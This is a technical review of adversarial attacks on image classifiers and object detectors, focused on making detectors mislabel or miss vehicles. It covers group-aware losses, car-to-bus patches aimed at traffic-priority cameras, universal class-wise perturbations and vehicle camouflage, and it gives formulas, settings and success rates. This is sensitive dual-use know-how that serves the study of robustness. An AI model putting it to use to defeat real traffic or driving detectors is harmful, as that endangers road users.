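In experiments by Kumano and colleagues, the standard attack pushed many images out of the right group, about 70% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet, among those that the normally trained models had first placed correctly by group. This contradicts their conclusion, drawn from the results above, that standard attacks "cannot cause superclass misclassification" when the groups follow visual similarity.

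A weaker version of the claim holds. Attacks on the group removed every correct group label from the normally trained models, while the standard attack left some. The advantage was smaller on adversarially trained models, especially on ImageNet, where the standard attack lowered superclass accuracy by 38.1 points and the best attack on the group lowered it by 42.7. Aiming at the group therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the total damage on ImageNet, compared with a third on CIFAR-100.

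The accuracy left after a standard attack includes both images that kept their exact label and images mislabeled within the same group. Normally trained models probably keep few exact labels, since they have almost no resistance to a 100-step attack. Adversarially trained models could keep many, and the 43.1% doesn't show how many of the images it counts have correct labels rather than within-group errors.

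Two choices in the experiment made the standard attack look better at moving labels out of their group. The table uses the best of four loss functions for each model. With ordinary cross-entropy, superclass accuracy on the normally trained models was slightly higher, at 30.1% on CIFAR-100 and 14.4% on ImageNet. The attacks also stopped only when the label had left the group, so an image that became a related class after five steps and an unrelated one after fifty counted as a cross-group error. Stopping at the first wrong label would probably have left more images inside their groups.

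Group size also affects the comparison between datasets. Every CIFAR-100 group has five classes, so four wrong labels would keep an image in its group. ImageNet's 1,000 classes were divided into 558 groups, averaging 1.79 classes each. At least 116 of those groups must contain a single class, where any wrong label is a cross-group error. This helps to explain why the standard attack did so well on ImageNet, as Kumano and colleagues recognised. A group of car, bus and truck lies between the two averages, with two related labels for each class.

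### How much more a distant label costs

The choice of target class has long been a standard part of testing attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. An untargeted attack can succeed by producing an easy class, but an attacker who needs the detector to report a person has to produce that label, however difficult it is.

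*Semantic Subgraph Extraction Attacks To Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, found that choosing a semantically similar target class reduced the size of the perturbation by up to 41% and the number of iterations by up to 23%. The tests used VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. These results fit Filus and Cruz-Duarte's finding that the choice of target matters mainly for weak or tightly limited attacks.

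A different problem is that the classes closest to car may not be other vehicles. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (March 2026), Zhang, Tian and colleagues studied driving scenes using segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Their attack also works differently, by planting a hidden trigger in the training data. To choose which labels to swap, they averaged a model's internal features for each class and measured the distances between the averages. The classes closest to car were road, pole, sidewalk and person, in that order. Neither car and truck nor car and bus was among the twenty closest pairs.

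Averages over pixels reflect surroundings as well as objects, and the distance between two averages is not the distance to a decision boundary. These distances also had little effect on one set of attacks, in which Zhang and colleagues trained models to relabel triggered cars as one of eleven background classes, from road to sky. The success rate was between 90.6% and 94.3% for every target class.

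### What happens in detectors

Instead of giving the true label, a detector can also report nothing at all. In the linear example, this would add a third boundary, between car and background, which an untargeted attack could cross before reaching either truck or person. The distance to this boundary is separate from the distance between two object labels. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the opposite change, from background to object, in attacks that flood YOLO detectors with false objects. These attacks needed a smaller perturbation to create a false object on empty background than on top of a real object.

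All three outcomes appear in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021), which studies small adversarial patches added digitally to photographs. The attack lowers the true class's score in the boxes around an object, giving more weight to boxes that overlap it well, and doesn't specify a replacement label. In one frame from D²-City, a collection of dashcam videos, the attack made Faster R-CNN label a car as a bus with 91% confidence. In another frame, one of five patch designs made SSD label a car as a person with 49% confidence, and the other four left the car undetected.

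These are single pictures, so they don't show how common each outcome is, and neither do the study's success rates. In a test called "vanishing a car ahead", Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if no box with the correct label overlapped the car, so a car labelled as a bus counted as vanished. Their method succeeded on 63.5% of frames with Faster R-CNN when patch area was limited to 5%, but the detector may have labelled some of those cars as buses or trucks.

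The same attack on people made Faster R-CNN give them labels such as teddy bear and dog. Person is the only class in its COCO group, so every mislabelled person is a cross-group error, whatever the attack. COCO does have classes closely related to cars, so errors on cars could fall within the group or outside it. The detectors in this study date from 2015 to 2018, and the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues, which covers newer ones, does not measure errors by group. A confusion table for attacked cars would show the split if it also gave the point at which the attack stopped.

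## How is an object pushed out of its class group, or to a chosen relative inside it?

An attacker who wants to force a cross-group error reliably has to design the attack around the group. One way is to pick a label outside the group, run an ordinary targeted attack towards it, and try another label if that fails. Another is to run a single attack whose loss depends on the scores of all the group's members. Most comparisons of these methods use image classifiers. For detectors, the closest experiments are two patch attacks from Ben-Gurion University. One pushes a car out of the group of car, bus and truck, and the other makes a detector label cars as buses.

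### Trying one outside label at a time

In their 2021 work on classifiers, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues ran a separate targeted attack towards each class outside the true group until one succeeded. Kumano and colleagues kept this method but started with the outside class that had the highest raw score on the clean image, since that class is usually the easiest to reach.

If the search tries every class, the order affects only the running time. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier, the full search took 170 minutes in the original order and 138 minutes in sorted order. Trying only the top five outside classes took 7 minutes and worked almost as well, leaving 25.7% of images in the right group instead of 25.4%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the full sorted search took more than 25 hours for 5,000 images, while the top-five search took 9 minutes.

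A COCO detector has 77 labels outside the group of car, truck and bus, so a shortlist would save time there too. But a detector adds a difficulty, because several boxes overlap on one car and the easiest outside label may differ from box to box.

### One loss for the whole group

An attack needs a loss, a single number that rises as the object leaves its group. Kumano and colleagues compared 15 such losses, built from the largest value in the group, the sum of the values, or their log-sum-exp, a smooth maximum computed as the logarithm of the summed exponentials.

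The hypothetical car box from earlier shows why some of these losses fail. Its softmax probabilities are 0.70 for car, 0.20 for truck, 0.06 for bus, and 0.02 each for person and "other". The attack changes the image to increase the loss, so it pushes a label's raw score up if the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is positive, and down if it is negative.

Ordinary cross-entropy, −ln p_car, has a gradient of 0.70 − 1 = −0.30 on car and a gradient equal to the label's probability on every other label. Increasing this loss therefore pushes the prediction more towards truck than person, because truck is more probable.

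An obvious fix is to add up the cross-entropies of car, truck and bus. However, each of the three terms pushes its own label down and the other two up. The total gradient on the raw score of label j is

3pⱼ − 1 if j is in the group, and 3pⱼ if it is not.

For car this is 3 × 0.70 − 1 = +1.10, so the attack raises the car score. The values for truck (−0.40) and bus (−0.82) are negative, so the attack lowers those scores. These changes increase the loss, which starts at 4.8. It reaches 11.5 if car rises to 0.98 while truck falls to 0.01 and bus to 0.001. If all three fell to 0.05, which would take the car out of its group, the loss would be only 9.0.

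Kumano and colleagues found the same conflict in practice. After 100 attack steps against a normally trained CIFAR-100 classifier, 77.2% of images were still classified in the correct group with summed cross-entropy, compared with 30.1% with ordinary cross-entropy, which ignores groups. The log-sum-exp of the three cross-entropies was no better, because it gives most weight to the least likely member. In the example, it still pushes car up by 0.64.

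Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm removes the conflict. If P is the group's total probability, here 0.96, the loss −ln P has the gradient

−pⱼ(1 − P)/P if j is in the group, and pⱼ if it is not.

All three vehicle scores now go down, but the push on car is only −0.03 because 1 − P is 0.04. The push weakens as P, the predicted probability that the object is a vehicle, approaches 1, which is known as the vanishing-gradient problem.

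PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it stalls only when P is so close to 1 that the computer rounds 1 − P to zero, making the gradient zero. This could explain why this loss left 6.6% of images in their group on the normally trained classifier but was competitive on the adversarially trained one, since adversarially trained models are usually less confident.

Another version adds the raw scores of each group's members and applies softmax to the totals, which makes the problem worse. If car's raw score is 5.0, the probabilities above correspond to raw scores of 3.7 for truck, 2.5 for bus, and 1.4 each for person and "other". The vehicle total is then 11.3, so the group's probability is 0.9999 instead of 0.96. Kumano and colleagues attribute this version's poor results to vanishing gradients.

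A margin loss avoids both problems by comparing raw scores directly:

L = (highest score outside the group) − (highest score inside it)

The object has left its group exactly when L is above zero. Its gradient is −1 on car and +1 on the leading outside label, regardless of the model's confidence. Two variants replace the highest group score with the sum or the log-sum-exp of the group's scores. The table compares the pushes, with person as the leading outside label.

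| Loss that the attack increases | car | truck | bus | person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of car alone | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Summed cross-entropy | +1.10 | −0.40 | −0.82 | +0.06 |
| −ln of summed probability | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.003 | +0.02 |
| Margin, highest group score | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Margin, sum of group scores | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Margin, log-sum-exp | −0.73 | −0.21 | −0.06 | +1 |

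Using only the highest group score can slow the attack. Suppose each step can move a raw score by 0.5. After three steps, car has fallen to 3.5 and person has risen to 2.9, but truck now has the label at 3.7. The fourth step lowers truck, so the label returns to car, and the fifth changes it to person. Lowering all three vehicle scores together takes four steps. In a real network the scores don't move independently, and lowering car may even raise truck. Kumano and colleagues describe this as oscillation, and think it is one reason the highest-score version falls behind in long attacks.

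The plain sum is inefficient because it gives full weight to group members that were never likely to win. After 100 steps, all three margin losses pushed every image out of its group on the normally trained classifiers. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, the plain sum left 35.4% of images in the right group, compared with 28.2% for the highest score and 27.8% for log-sum-exp. Weighting each score in the sum by its probability gave the best result, 26.3%. With a single step, log-sum-exp did slightly better than this weighted sum. The margin losses differ far less from each other than from summed cross-entropy.

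### Losses built on a class tree

Jeanneret and colleagues replaced the single fixed group with a tree, so the attacker can choose how far the wrong label should be from the true one. Their three losses are all cross-entropies that differ in which labels enter the softmax. In the example tree below, car, truck and bus share a parent at height 1 and share an ancestor with person and "other" at height 2.

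The Lower Hierarchical Attack is meant to cause an error within the group, so it keeps only labels within a chosen distance of the true one. At distance 1, these are car, truck and bus. Car has 0.70/0.96 = 0.73 of their total probability, so the gradient is −0.27 on car, +0.21 on truck, +0.06 on bus and zero on person.

The Greater Hierarchical Attack keeps the true label and every class at the chosen distance or beyond. At distance 2, these are car, person and "other", with gradients of −0.05, +0.03 and +0.03. Truck and bus have no gradient, so the attack does not push their scores down. If car's score falls faster than person's rises, the detector labels the object a truck, which is still in the group the attack was supposed to leave.

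The Node-based Hierarchical Attack addresses that gap by lowering the parent's score, which is the highest raw score among its children. While car has the highest score, the gradients are the same as in the previous attack. Once truck overtakes car, the attack starts to lower truck's score. Its loss is the group cross-entropy with the maximum in place of the sum.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested all three attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that recognises 1,010 species, using 50 steps of PGD. The node-based attack caused the most distant mistakes, raising the average hierarchical distance by 0.86 to 1.67 over ordinary PGD depending on the chosen height, but it was the least successful at changing labels. The attack on near relatives worked about as well as ordinary PGD when it was allowed a wide enough range of relatives, and at distances of 5 and 6 it did better by less than 0.1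 percentage points. The attacks therefore succeeded on fewer images when they required more distant mistakes.

A later classifier paper, *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025), also controls the result through the stopping rule. Its attacks target models that assign a coarse class, such as vehicle, and a fine class within it. Their losses come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the parts of the input. One attack stops when the coarse label changes, and the other stops when only the fine label has changed.

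### What changes with sigmoid scores and objectness

With independent sigmoids, each label's cross-entropy affects only that label's raw score, so the conflict in the summed version disappears. If the car box had the same five numbers as sigmoid scores, the gradients would be −0.30 on car, −0.80 on truck and −0.94 on bus. The attack would lower all three raw scores, as intended, but it would still push hardest on bus, the least likely of the three to be reported. An attacker can fix this by minimising −ln(1 − p) for each vehicle label instead, which pushes each raw score down in proportion to its probability: 0.70 for car, 0.20 for truck and 0.06 for bus.

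By default, the detector then stops reporting the object, so an attacker who wants it reported as a person has to raise the person score separately. With an objectness of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.25, the person class score has to rise from 0.02 to about 0.28 while all three vehicle scores drop below that. A margin loss still pushes the scores in the right directions, but a positive margin is no longer enough, because the winning label also has to exceed the threshold.

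Many attacks minimise the product of objectness and class score, which for the car box is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. The gradient of this product is 0.19 with respect to car's raw class score and 0.06 with respect to the raw objectness score. The class gradient is three times larger because objectness is closer to 1, where a sigmoid is flatter. An attack on the product may therefore change the label more than it hides the object. But these gradients are with respect to the detector's outputs, and how easily the pixels can change each output depends on the network.

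### Pushing a parked car out of the vehicle group

Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, tested a group loss on a real car in an underground car park. They attached flat screens displaying adversarial patches to the back and left side of the car. A phone camera filmed the car from four metres away while moving around it. The detector was YOLOv2, trained on COCO, with a detection threshold of 0.5, and the attackers had its weights.

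A patch that works from behind may fail from the side, so Hoory and colleagues divided the range of views into sections and optimised patches for each one. During training, they pasted candidate patches onto the screens in 471 video frames and randomly varied the brightness, contrast and noise. They switched the patches by hand as the camera moved, but a real attack would need a sensor to track the camera.

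The attack minimised the highest value in the image of one of three quantities, which were the objectness score, the probability of car, and the product of the two. A further term kept the patches smooth enough for a camera to capture. Any frame without a detection labelled car counted as a success.

Hoory and colleagues then noticed that some successful frames labelled the car as a bus or truck. They pointed out that such an error may hardly matter to an automated vehicle, and changed the loss to

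J = α · TV(p) + Σ Loss(f(x), y), summed over y = car, bus and truck

where TV(p) measures how rough the patch p is, α is its weight, and f(x) is the detector's output on the patched image x. They called the result a semantic patch.

This sum over the group avoids the conflict of summed cross-entropy because it adds probabilities. If one box has the highest probability for all three labels, the class version equals P, the group's total probability. Minimising P lowers all three scores, but has the same weakness as −ln P when the detector is confident.

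Both sets of patches went through a test covering a quarter of a circle, from the side of the car to its back.

| Patches and measure | Objectness loss | Class loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patches, flat success rate | 40% | 41.3% | 80% |
| Semantic patches, group success rate | 44.3% | 35.2% | 72% |

With the product loss, the detector detected no car, bus or truck in 72% of frames. Its labels were instead mostly cake, boat, person and traffic light. If the group were COCO's whole vehicle supercategory, which includes boats, the boat labels would not count as successes and the success rate would be lower.

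The 80% and 72% success rates come from different patches, recordings and scoring rules, so the drop does not show how much harder it is to push an object out of its group. The ordinary patches' group success rate is missing, but applying the stricter rule to the first recording would have provided it without any new filming. If the detector reported only a bus or truck in more than 8 of every 100 frames with the ordinary patches, their group rate was below 72% and the semantic patches were better at the task; if in fewer, the semantic patches were worse.

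The objectness column gives some idea of how much the recordings vary. Objectness doesn't depend on the label, so summing its loss over three labels only triples it, and the semantic and ordinary patches should be nearly the same. On the same frames, a group rate can't exceed a flat rate, but the group rate was 4.3 points higher. Differences in training or filming must account for at least those 4.3 points, about half the gap between 80% and 72%.

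Other results vary even more. When the camera viewed from the left side, the attack using the product loss succeeded in 90% of frames with one patch per screen but in 12% when it switched between two patches. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so several hundred frames from one pass of the camera are not independent trials.

The screens alone probably don't explain the successes, at least from the side, because the detector found the car in every frame from the left when the screens showed the objectness patches. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable pattern can remove all three vehicle labels from a real car in most frames of a recording, though it can't establish a success rate for other places or other cars.

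In Hoory and colleagues' follow-up tests, the quarter-circle attack appeared effective only in a narrow range of conditions. The best flat rate fell from 80% to 23.2% at noon on a sunny day, as sunlight reflected off the screens. Patches optimised for a Hyundai Elantra succeeded in 71% of frames on a Fiat Tipo of similar colour and shape, and in 51% on a Toyota Corolla of a different colour. The attack reached at most 13.8% on YOLOv3 and didn't work on two region-based detectors, Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

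Hoory and colleagues analysed the three losses, and their results also fit the gradient arithmetic. They were surprised that patches made with the product loss barely reduced objectness, and concluded that the class score was easier to lower. With the class loss, YOLOv2 still drew a box around the car in their example image but labelled it a person.

### Removing every label at once

Later camouflage attacks cover the whole vehicle with a pattern and mostly aim to hide it. Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, argued that lowering only the score of the true class may leave the object detected under another label. Their loss therefore covers every class the detector knows. It considers boxes that overlap the vehicle by more than 0.5 and multiplies each class score by objectness. If d is the highest product among all those boxes and classes, the attack minimises

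L = −ln(1 − d)

For the invented car box, d is 0.63 and the loss is 0.99. If the label changes to truck with a confidence of 0.675, as in the table in the first section, the loss rises to 1.12. Under this loss, neither a within-group error nor a confident cross-group error counts as progress. The loss gets close to zero only when every label has low confidence.

Taking the logarithm of 1 − d also keeps the gradient useful when the detector is confident. With sigmoid scores, it raises the gradient on the car score from 0.19 to 0.51 and the gradient on objectness from 0.06 to 0.17. The overlap rule leaves one loophole, since a badly placed box that overlaps the vehicle by less than half adds nothing to the loss.

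Suryanto and colleagues compared this loss with the one from DTA, their earlier camouflage method, in a driving simulator. Both versions used ACTIVE's texture mapping and random image changes, but left out two loss terms that make the pattern look more natural. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 93.0% on unpainted cars to 24.7% with the older loss and 22.5% with the new one. The difference is small, but average precision for cars doesn't show whether the detector missed a car or called it a truck, and the new loss was meant to prevent the second outcome. Counting the labels the detector still gave the cars would have tested this directly. ACTIVE's patterns also reduced detection of trucks and buses, but that comparison was with other complete methods, so it can't isolate the loss's effect.

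The all-class loss did not become standard. *RAUCA* (2024), another vehicle camouflage method, multiplies objectness, overlap and the score for the car class only. Once the detector labels a car as a truck, the loss for that box can fall little further. The paper's stated aim is for the vehicle to be either misclassified or undetected.

YOLOv8 has no objectness score, so an attack on it has to target the class scores. In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) tried to lower the confidence of all classes in boxes that lie mostly on a simulated truck. YOLOv8's average precision on their test images fell to about 1%. They also reduced the overlap between predicted boxes and the truck, and found that this helped lower the class scores further.

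Hiding the vehicle was still the main goal in March 2026. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs to blend in with their surroundings. They reported that average precision fell by more than 38%.

### Turning cars into buses

For an error inside the group, the attacker chooses the new label and has to keep the box's score above the detection threshold. In the car example with softmax, a targeted attack toward bus increases ln p_bus. Its gradient pushes the bus logit up by 0.94, the car logit down by 0.70 and the truck logit down by 0.20. The attack needs no special group loss. In a detector, however, the car score can fall before the bus score has risen, and the box then drops below the threshold.

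Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, dealt with this problem in a patch for car bonnets. They had in mind traffic systems that watch roads through fixed cameras and give buses or emergency vehicles priority. One pattern has to work on any car, at different distances and angles. Its loss is

L = λ₁ · L_car + (1 − λ₁) · L_bus + λ₂ · TV

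L_car is small when the car score is low, L_bus is small when the bus score is high, and TV again measures roughness. The first two terms are binary cross-entropies. Shapira and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.2, so raising the bus score counted four times as much as lowering the car score. In YOLOv3 and later versions with sigmoid scores, raising the bus score doesn't by itself lower the car score, so the loss needs both terms.

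The choice of boxes mattered as much as the loss. Once the patch starts to work, some boxes are no longer labelled car, and an attack that follows only boxes labelled car misses them. Shapira and colleagues instead selected every candidate box that overlapped a car found in the clean image, whatever its current label. They selected the boxes before non-maximum suppression, which is class-aware in these detectors and would keep a leftover car box next to the bus box.

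They trained the patch on 1,500 frames from a traffic video and tested it digitally on 1,084 cars in another 500 frames of the same video. YOLOv5s, a small one-stage detector, labelled 94.6% of the cars as buses, compared with 4.2% for a patch of random colours. When they trained and tested the patch on different videos, the rate was still between 88.0% and 93.5%. Selecting boxes by their current label instead of their overlap reduced the rate to 55.3%.

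The 94.6% of cars reported as buses includes some that the detector also still reported as cars. Shapira and colleagues give a rate of 12.2% for these double detections. The two percentages add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of the cars are in both counts. The share of cars reported as buses but not also as cars is therefore between 82.4% and 87.8%. A double detection may be enough for the attacker if a traffic system acts on any bus it detects, but it could reveal the attack if the system checks whether two vehicles occupy the same space.

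In the physical test, a printed patch on two remote-controlled toy cars made the detector label them as buses 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a random pattern. Each video had only about 80 frames. A demonstration video shows a full-size car, but without a measured success rate.

The patch was much less reliable on detectors it had not been optimised for. The patch optimised for YOLOv5s changed 9.7% of cars to buses on YOLOv3 and 47.8% on Faster R-CNN. A single patch trained on three YOLO versions together changed 77.8% to 87.6% of cars on those three and 56.9% on Faster R-CNN. All of these detectors are now old, and in the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues, a digital mislabelling attack barely affected the newer DINO. However, that attack used small perturbations, so the result doesn't settle how DINO would respond to a patch.

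The car-to-bus patch has among the highest success rates of the attacks described so far on the flat measure, but even a perfect version would score zero on the group measure if car, bus and truck form the group. Shapira and colleagues also tried truck as the target and reached 88.9%, slightly less than for bus. They tested no target outside the vehicle group, so their results can't show whether a relative such as bus is an easier target than an unrelated label such as person.

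## How can one perturbation hit every vehicle class and spare the rest?

The car-to-bus patch affects only the cars that carry it. An attacker who can alter every frame from a camera could add one fixed pattern to all of them, but the pattern would also cover pedestrians, signs and traffic lights. To hit only vehicles, the pattern has to work on many images, affect every class in the group and leave the other classes alone. Researchers have come closest with image classifiers, where one perturbation lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points on a group of vehicle classes and by about 20 on the other classes. The closest attacks on detectors each meet only some of these requirements.

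### One pattern for many images

For an image classifier, a universal perturbation v has to satisfy

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most images x, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

where k(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe the original algorithm, which dates from 2017. It goes through a set of images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise, it finds the smallest addition that pushes the image over a decision boundary, adds it to v and pulls the result back inside the bound. It stops once v fools a large enough share of the images.

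Later methods train v like the weights of a network. They repeatedly average a loss over a batch of images and use its gradient to update v, which is faster than the original algorithm and usually works better. On the ImageNet classifier VGG16, the original algorithm changed the predicted label of 78.3% of images, and the best method in the 2021 survey changed 97.4%.

One pattern can work on many images because the directions that fool the model overlap from image to image. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, collected separate perturbations for many images of handwritten digits and looked for shared directions. Random mixtures of the five strongest directions fooled the classifier on 36% of images on average. For an adversarially trained classifier, the figure was 1.7%, so its weaknesses differed much more from image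 to image.

Gupta and colleagues also built a universal perturbation for one class at a time, using only the classifier's weights. They removed the network's nonlinear steps, which leaves a single matrix with one row uₖ for each class k. The perturbation against class j is then

vⱼ = ε · sign( average of uₖ over all k ≠ j, minus uⱼ )

The perturbation lowers the score of class j and raises the average score of the others. On five ImageNet classifiers, it changed the label of 34% to 52% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random noise. The rate varied widely by class. On VGG16, it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

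The formula has no term that protects other classes. It also treats related classes like any other alternative, so a perturbation against car tends to raise the score for truck. To attack the whole group, an attacker could average the rows for car, bus and truck, and subtract the result from the average of the rows outside the group.

### A second loss for the classes to spare

Optimising v only on pictures of the chosen classes also lowers accuracy on the other classes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) tried this in *CD-UAP* (class-discriminative universal adversarial perturbation) with five CIFAR-100 classes and a ResNet56 classifier. Accuracy fell from 65.2% to 2.0% on the five classes and from 70.4% to 16.8% on the other 95.

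Their solution was to minimise two losses together:

L = α · L_chosen + β · L_spared

For a picture from a chosen class, with clean label c and raw scores z,

L_chosen = max(0, z_c − highest other score)

The loss is positive while c has the highest score, and zero once another label has a higher one. For a picture from a spared class, L_spared is the cross-entropy with the clean label.

In the invented car box from earlier sections, the raw scores are 5.0 for car and 3.7 for truck, so the first loss, L_chosen, is 1.3. Once the truck score passes the car score, L_chosen is zero and no longer influences the perturbation, which can then be adjusted to protect other classes. If the attack minimised the car score instead, it would keep lowering that score after the label had changed. Zhang and colleagues found that losses of that kind overwhelmed the protective term.

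The mix of training pictures matters just as much. Five classes out of 100 make up only a twentieth of a random batch, so the loss term that protects the other classes dominates. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew half of every batch from the chosen classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy lost on the 5 chosen classes | Accuracy lost on the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen classes only | 63.2 points | 53.7 points |
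| Random mix of all classes | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Half chosen, half other | 48.8 points | 17.3 points |

The balanced version did 14.4 points less damage to the chosen classes than training on those classes alone, but it also did 36.4 points less damage to the other classes. Raising β spares the other classes further but weakens the attack on the chosen ones.

CIFAR-100 has two vehicle groups. "Vehicles 1" contains bicycle, bus, motorcycle, pickup truck and train, and "vehicles 2" contains lawn mower, rocket, streetcar, tank and tractor. There is no car class. Zhang and colleagues attacked the two groups separately and together, with the perturbation bounded at 10/255. The table gives the accuracy lost, in points.

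| Group attacked | VGG19, group | VGG19, other classes | ResNet56, group | ResNet56, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles 1 | 44.0 | 18.0 | 51.6 | 20.4 |
| Vehicles 2 | 53.4 | 21.3 | 62.2 | 21.9 |
| Both vehicle groups | 46.0 | 19.8 | 54.7 | 21.4 |
| Average of all 20 groups, attacked singly | 49.3 | 16.7 | 51.5 | 17.3 |

The attack is selective, but it also harms the other classes. When the target was vehicles 1, ResNet56's accuracy on the other classes fell 20.4 points from a clean accuracy of 69.6%, a loss of nearly three in ten correct answers, which a user would probably notice.

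Vehicles seem to suit a shared perturbation. Attacking two groups together usually does less damage than the average of the two separate attacks. Of the ten pairs that Zhang and colleagues tried, the vehicle pair had the smallest shortfall, 2.7 points on VGG19 and 2.2 on ResNet56. The other nine had shortfalls between 4.2 and 13.4 points. The vehicle groups may share features that a single pattern can suppress, but aquatic mammals and fish also look alike, and their shortfall was about 7 points on both classifiers.

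Results on ImageNet were also mixed. With the perturbation bounded at 15/255, four classifiers lost 65 to 79 points on a group of three aircraft classes and 37 to 47 on an unrelated set of racket, radiator and radio. They lost only 20 to 43 points on a group of space objects, so being related was not enough to make classes easy to attack together.

These drops in accuracy are flat measures that ignore how the classes are grouped. If the classifier labels a bus as a train, the attack counts as a success and L_chosen reaches zero for that picture, even though both classes belong to vehicles 1. The group success rate could therefore be much lower than the flat one. The group margin from the previous section would fix this problem in L_chosen.

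An attacker may also want to choose which wrong label the model predicts. In 2020 Benz and colleagues introduced a double-targeted universal perturbation, which makes a model assign pictures of one chosen class to a chosen wrong class and limits the effect on other pictures. In the notation above, the first loss becomes max(0, highest other score − z_target), which stays positive until the target label has the highest score. For a vehicle group, the target could be a class outside the group or a related class such as bus.

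### All objects of a class at once in CenterNet

Detectors are harder to attack this way because one image can contain many objects, each with many candidate detections. *Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed attacking all objects of a class together in CenterNet, a 2019 detector that doesn't use preset boxes. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest version of this attack.

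CenterNet produces one heatmap for each class. Each pixel's value is the score for an object of that class being centred there, and by default a peak above 0.3 becomes a detection. Xie and colleagues found that an attack that lowers the scores of the pixels that produced detections barely reduced mAP. Sometimes a neighbouring pixel produced almost the same box. In other cases the centre of a person disappeared, but new centres appeared in the top and bottom halves of the body, and CenterNet labelled both as a person.

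Nearly all the pixels that restored a detection had started with scores just below the threshold. Xie and colleagues call these runner-up pixels, and they play the same role as the second, overlapping box in the first section's example. To include these pixels, the attack selects its targets with a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.3, which raised the share of mAP destroyed by more than 10 percentage points.

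The dense version of the attack changes nearly every pixel of the image by a small amount:

1. For each class that CenterNet finds in the image, the attack collects the heatmap pixels where that class scores above 0.1. These form the class's target set.
2. It adds up the cross-entropy over each target set and computes the gradient with respect to the image.
3. It divides each class's gradient by its own largest entry, so that all classes have the same peak strength, and adds the gradients together.
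4. It moves every pixel value by a small fixed step, using only the sign of the total.
5. It drops target pixels that have changed label or fallen below 0.1, and starts again with the rest, for at most 30 rounds.

The sparse version is designed to change as few pixels as possible. It takes the class with the highest total score, estimates which other class the target pixels can reach most easily, and approximates the boundary between the two classes as flat. It then changes the image one coordinate at a time, starting with the one that matters most for crossing that boundary. After processing one class's target set, it moves on to the next.

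The results below are for CenterNet with the DLA34 backbone, the stronger of the two tested.

| Attack | Dataset | mAP before | mAP after | Pixels changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Pascal VOC | 79% | 11% | 0.3% | 117 s |
| Dense | Pascal VOC | 79% | 5% | 99% | 1.2 s |
| Sparse | COCO | 37% | 3% | 0.7% | 216 s |
| Dense | COCO | 37% | 0.2% | 99% | 4.9 s |

Despite its name, the category-wise attack targets every class in the image, and average precision fell by roughly the same percentage for each class on Pascal VOC. It also computes a new perturbation for every image, so it isn't universal.

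An attacker could restrict the attack to vehicles by keeping only the target sets of car, bus and truck. But the loss would have no term to preserve pedestrian detections, and the CD-UAP experiments suggest that much of the damage would spread to them. The rule for dropping pixels would also need to change, because a pixel currently leaves the car set once its label becomes bus. To push objects out of the vehicle group, the attack would have to keep each pixel until its car, bus and truck scores were all low.

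Newer detectors may resist such perturbations better, at least when the attacker lacks their weights. DINO resisted better under that condition in the 2026 benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

### Keeping cars from drowning out buses

A perturbation meant for a whole group of classes can fail on the rarer ones. Suppose an image has nine candidate boxes on cars and one on a bus. If the attack averages its loss over all ten, the bus box contributes a tenth of the total, and the attack can make good progress without affecting the bus.

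Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, addressed this in an attack they built for training more resistant detectors. They average the loss within each class first, and then across the C classes in the image:

L = (1/C) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ [ min(ℓ_label, 6) + min(ℓ_box, 6) ]

Here nᵢ is the number of candidate boxes matched to objects of class i, ℓ_label is a box's classification loss, and ℓ_box is the loss for its position and size. In the ten-box example, the bus box now has half of the total weight and each car box has an eighteenth.

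Limiting the cross-entropy to 6 prevents a single box from dominating. This limit corresponds to a probability of about 0.25% for the true label. Once a box's probability falls below that, the attack gains nothing by lowering it further and can improve only by working on other boxes.

The attack on CenterNet balanced the gradients instead of the losses, which can give different results. Averaging the loss gives the bus as much weight as the cars, but the bus's gradient will still be small if its scores hardly respond to pixel changes. Dividing each gradient by its largest entry corrects for that too.

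Chen and colleagues tested the attack on SSD with ten steps and a bound of 8/255. On Pascal VOC, it reduced mAP from 75.2% to 0.6%. A version that limited each box's loss but didn't average by class reduced it to 1.5%. On COCO, the attack reduced mAP from 45.1% to 0.3%, while standard attacks on either half of the loss reduced it to about 3%.

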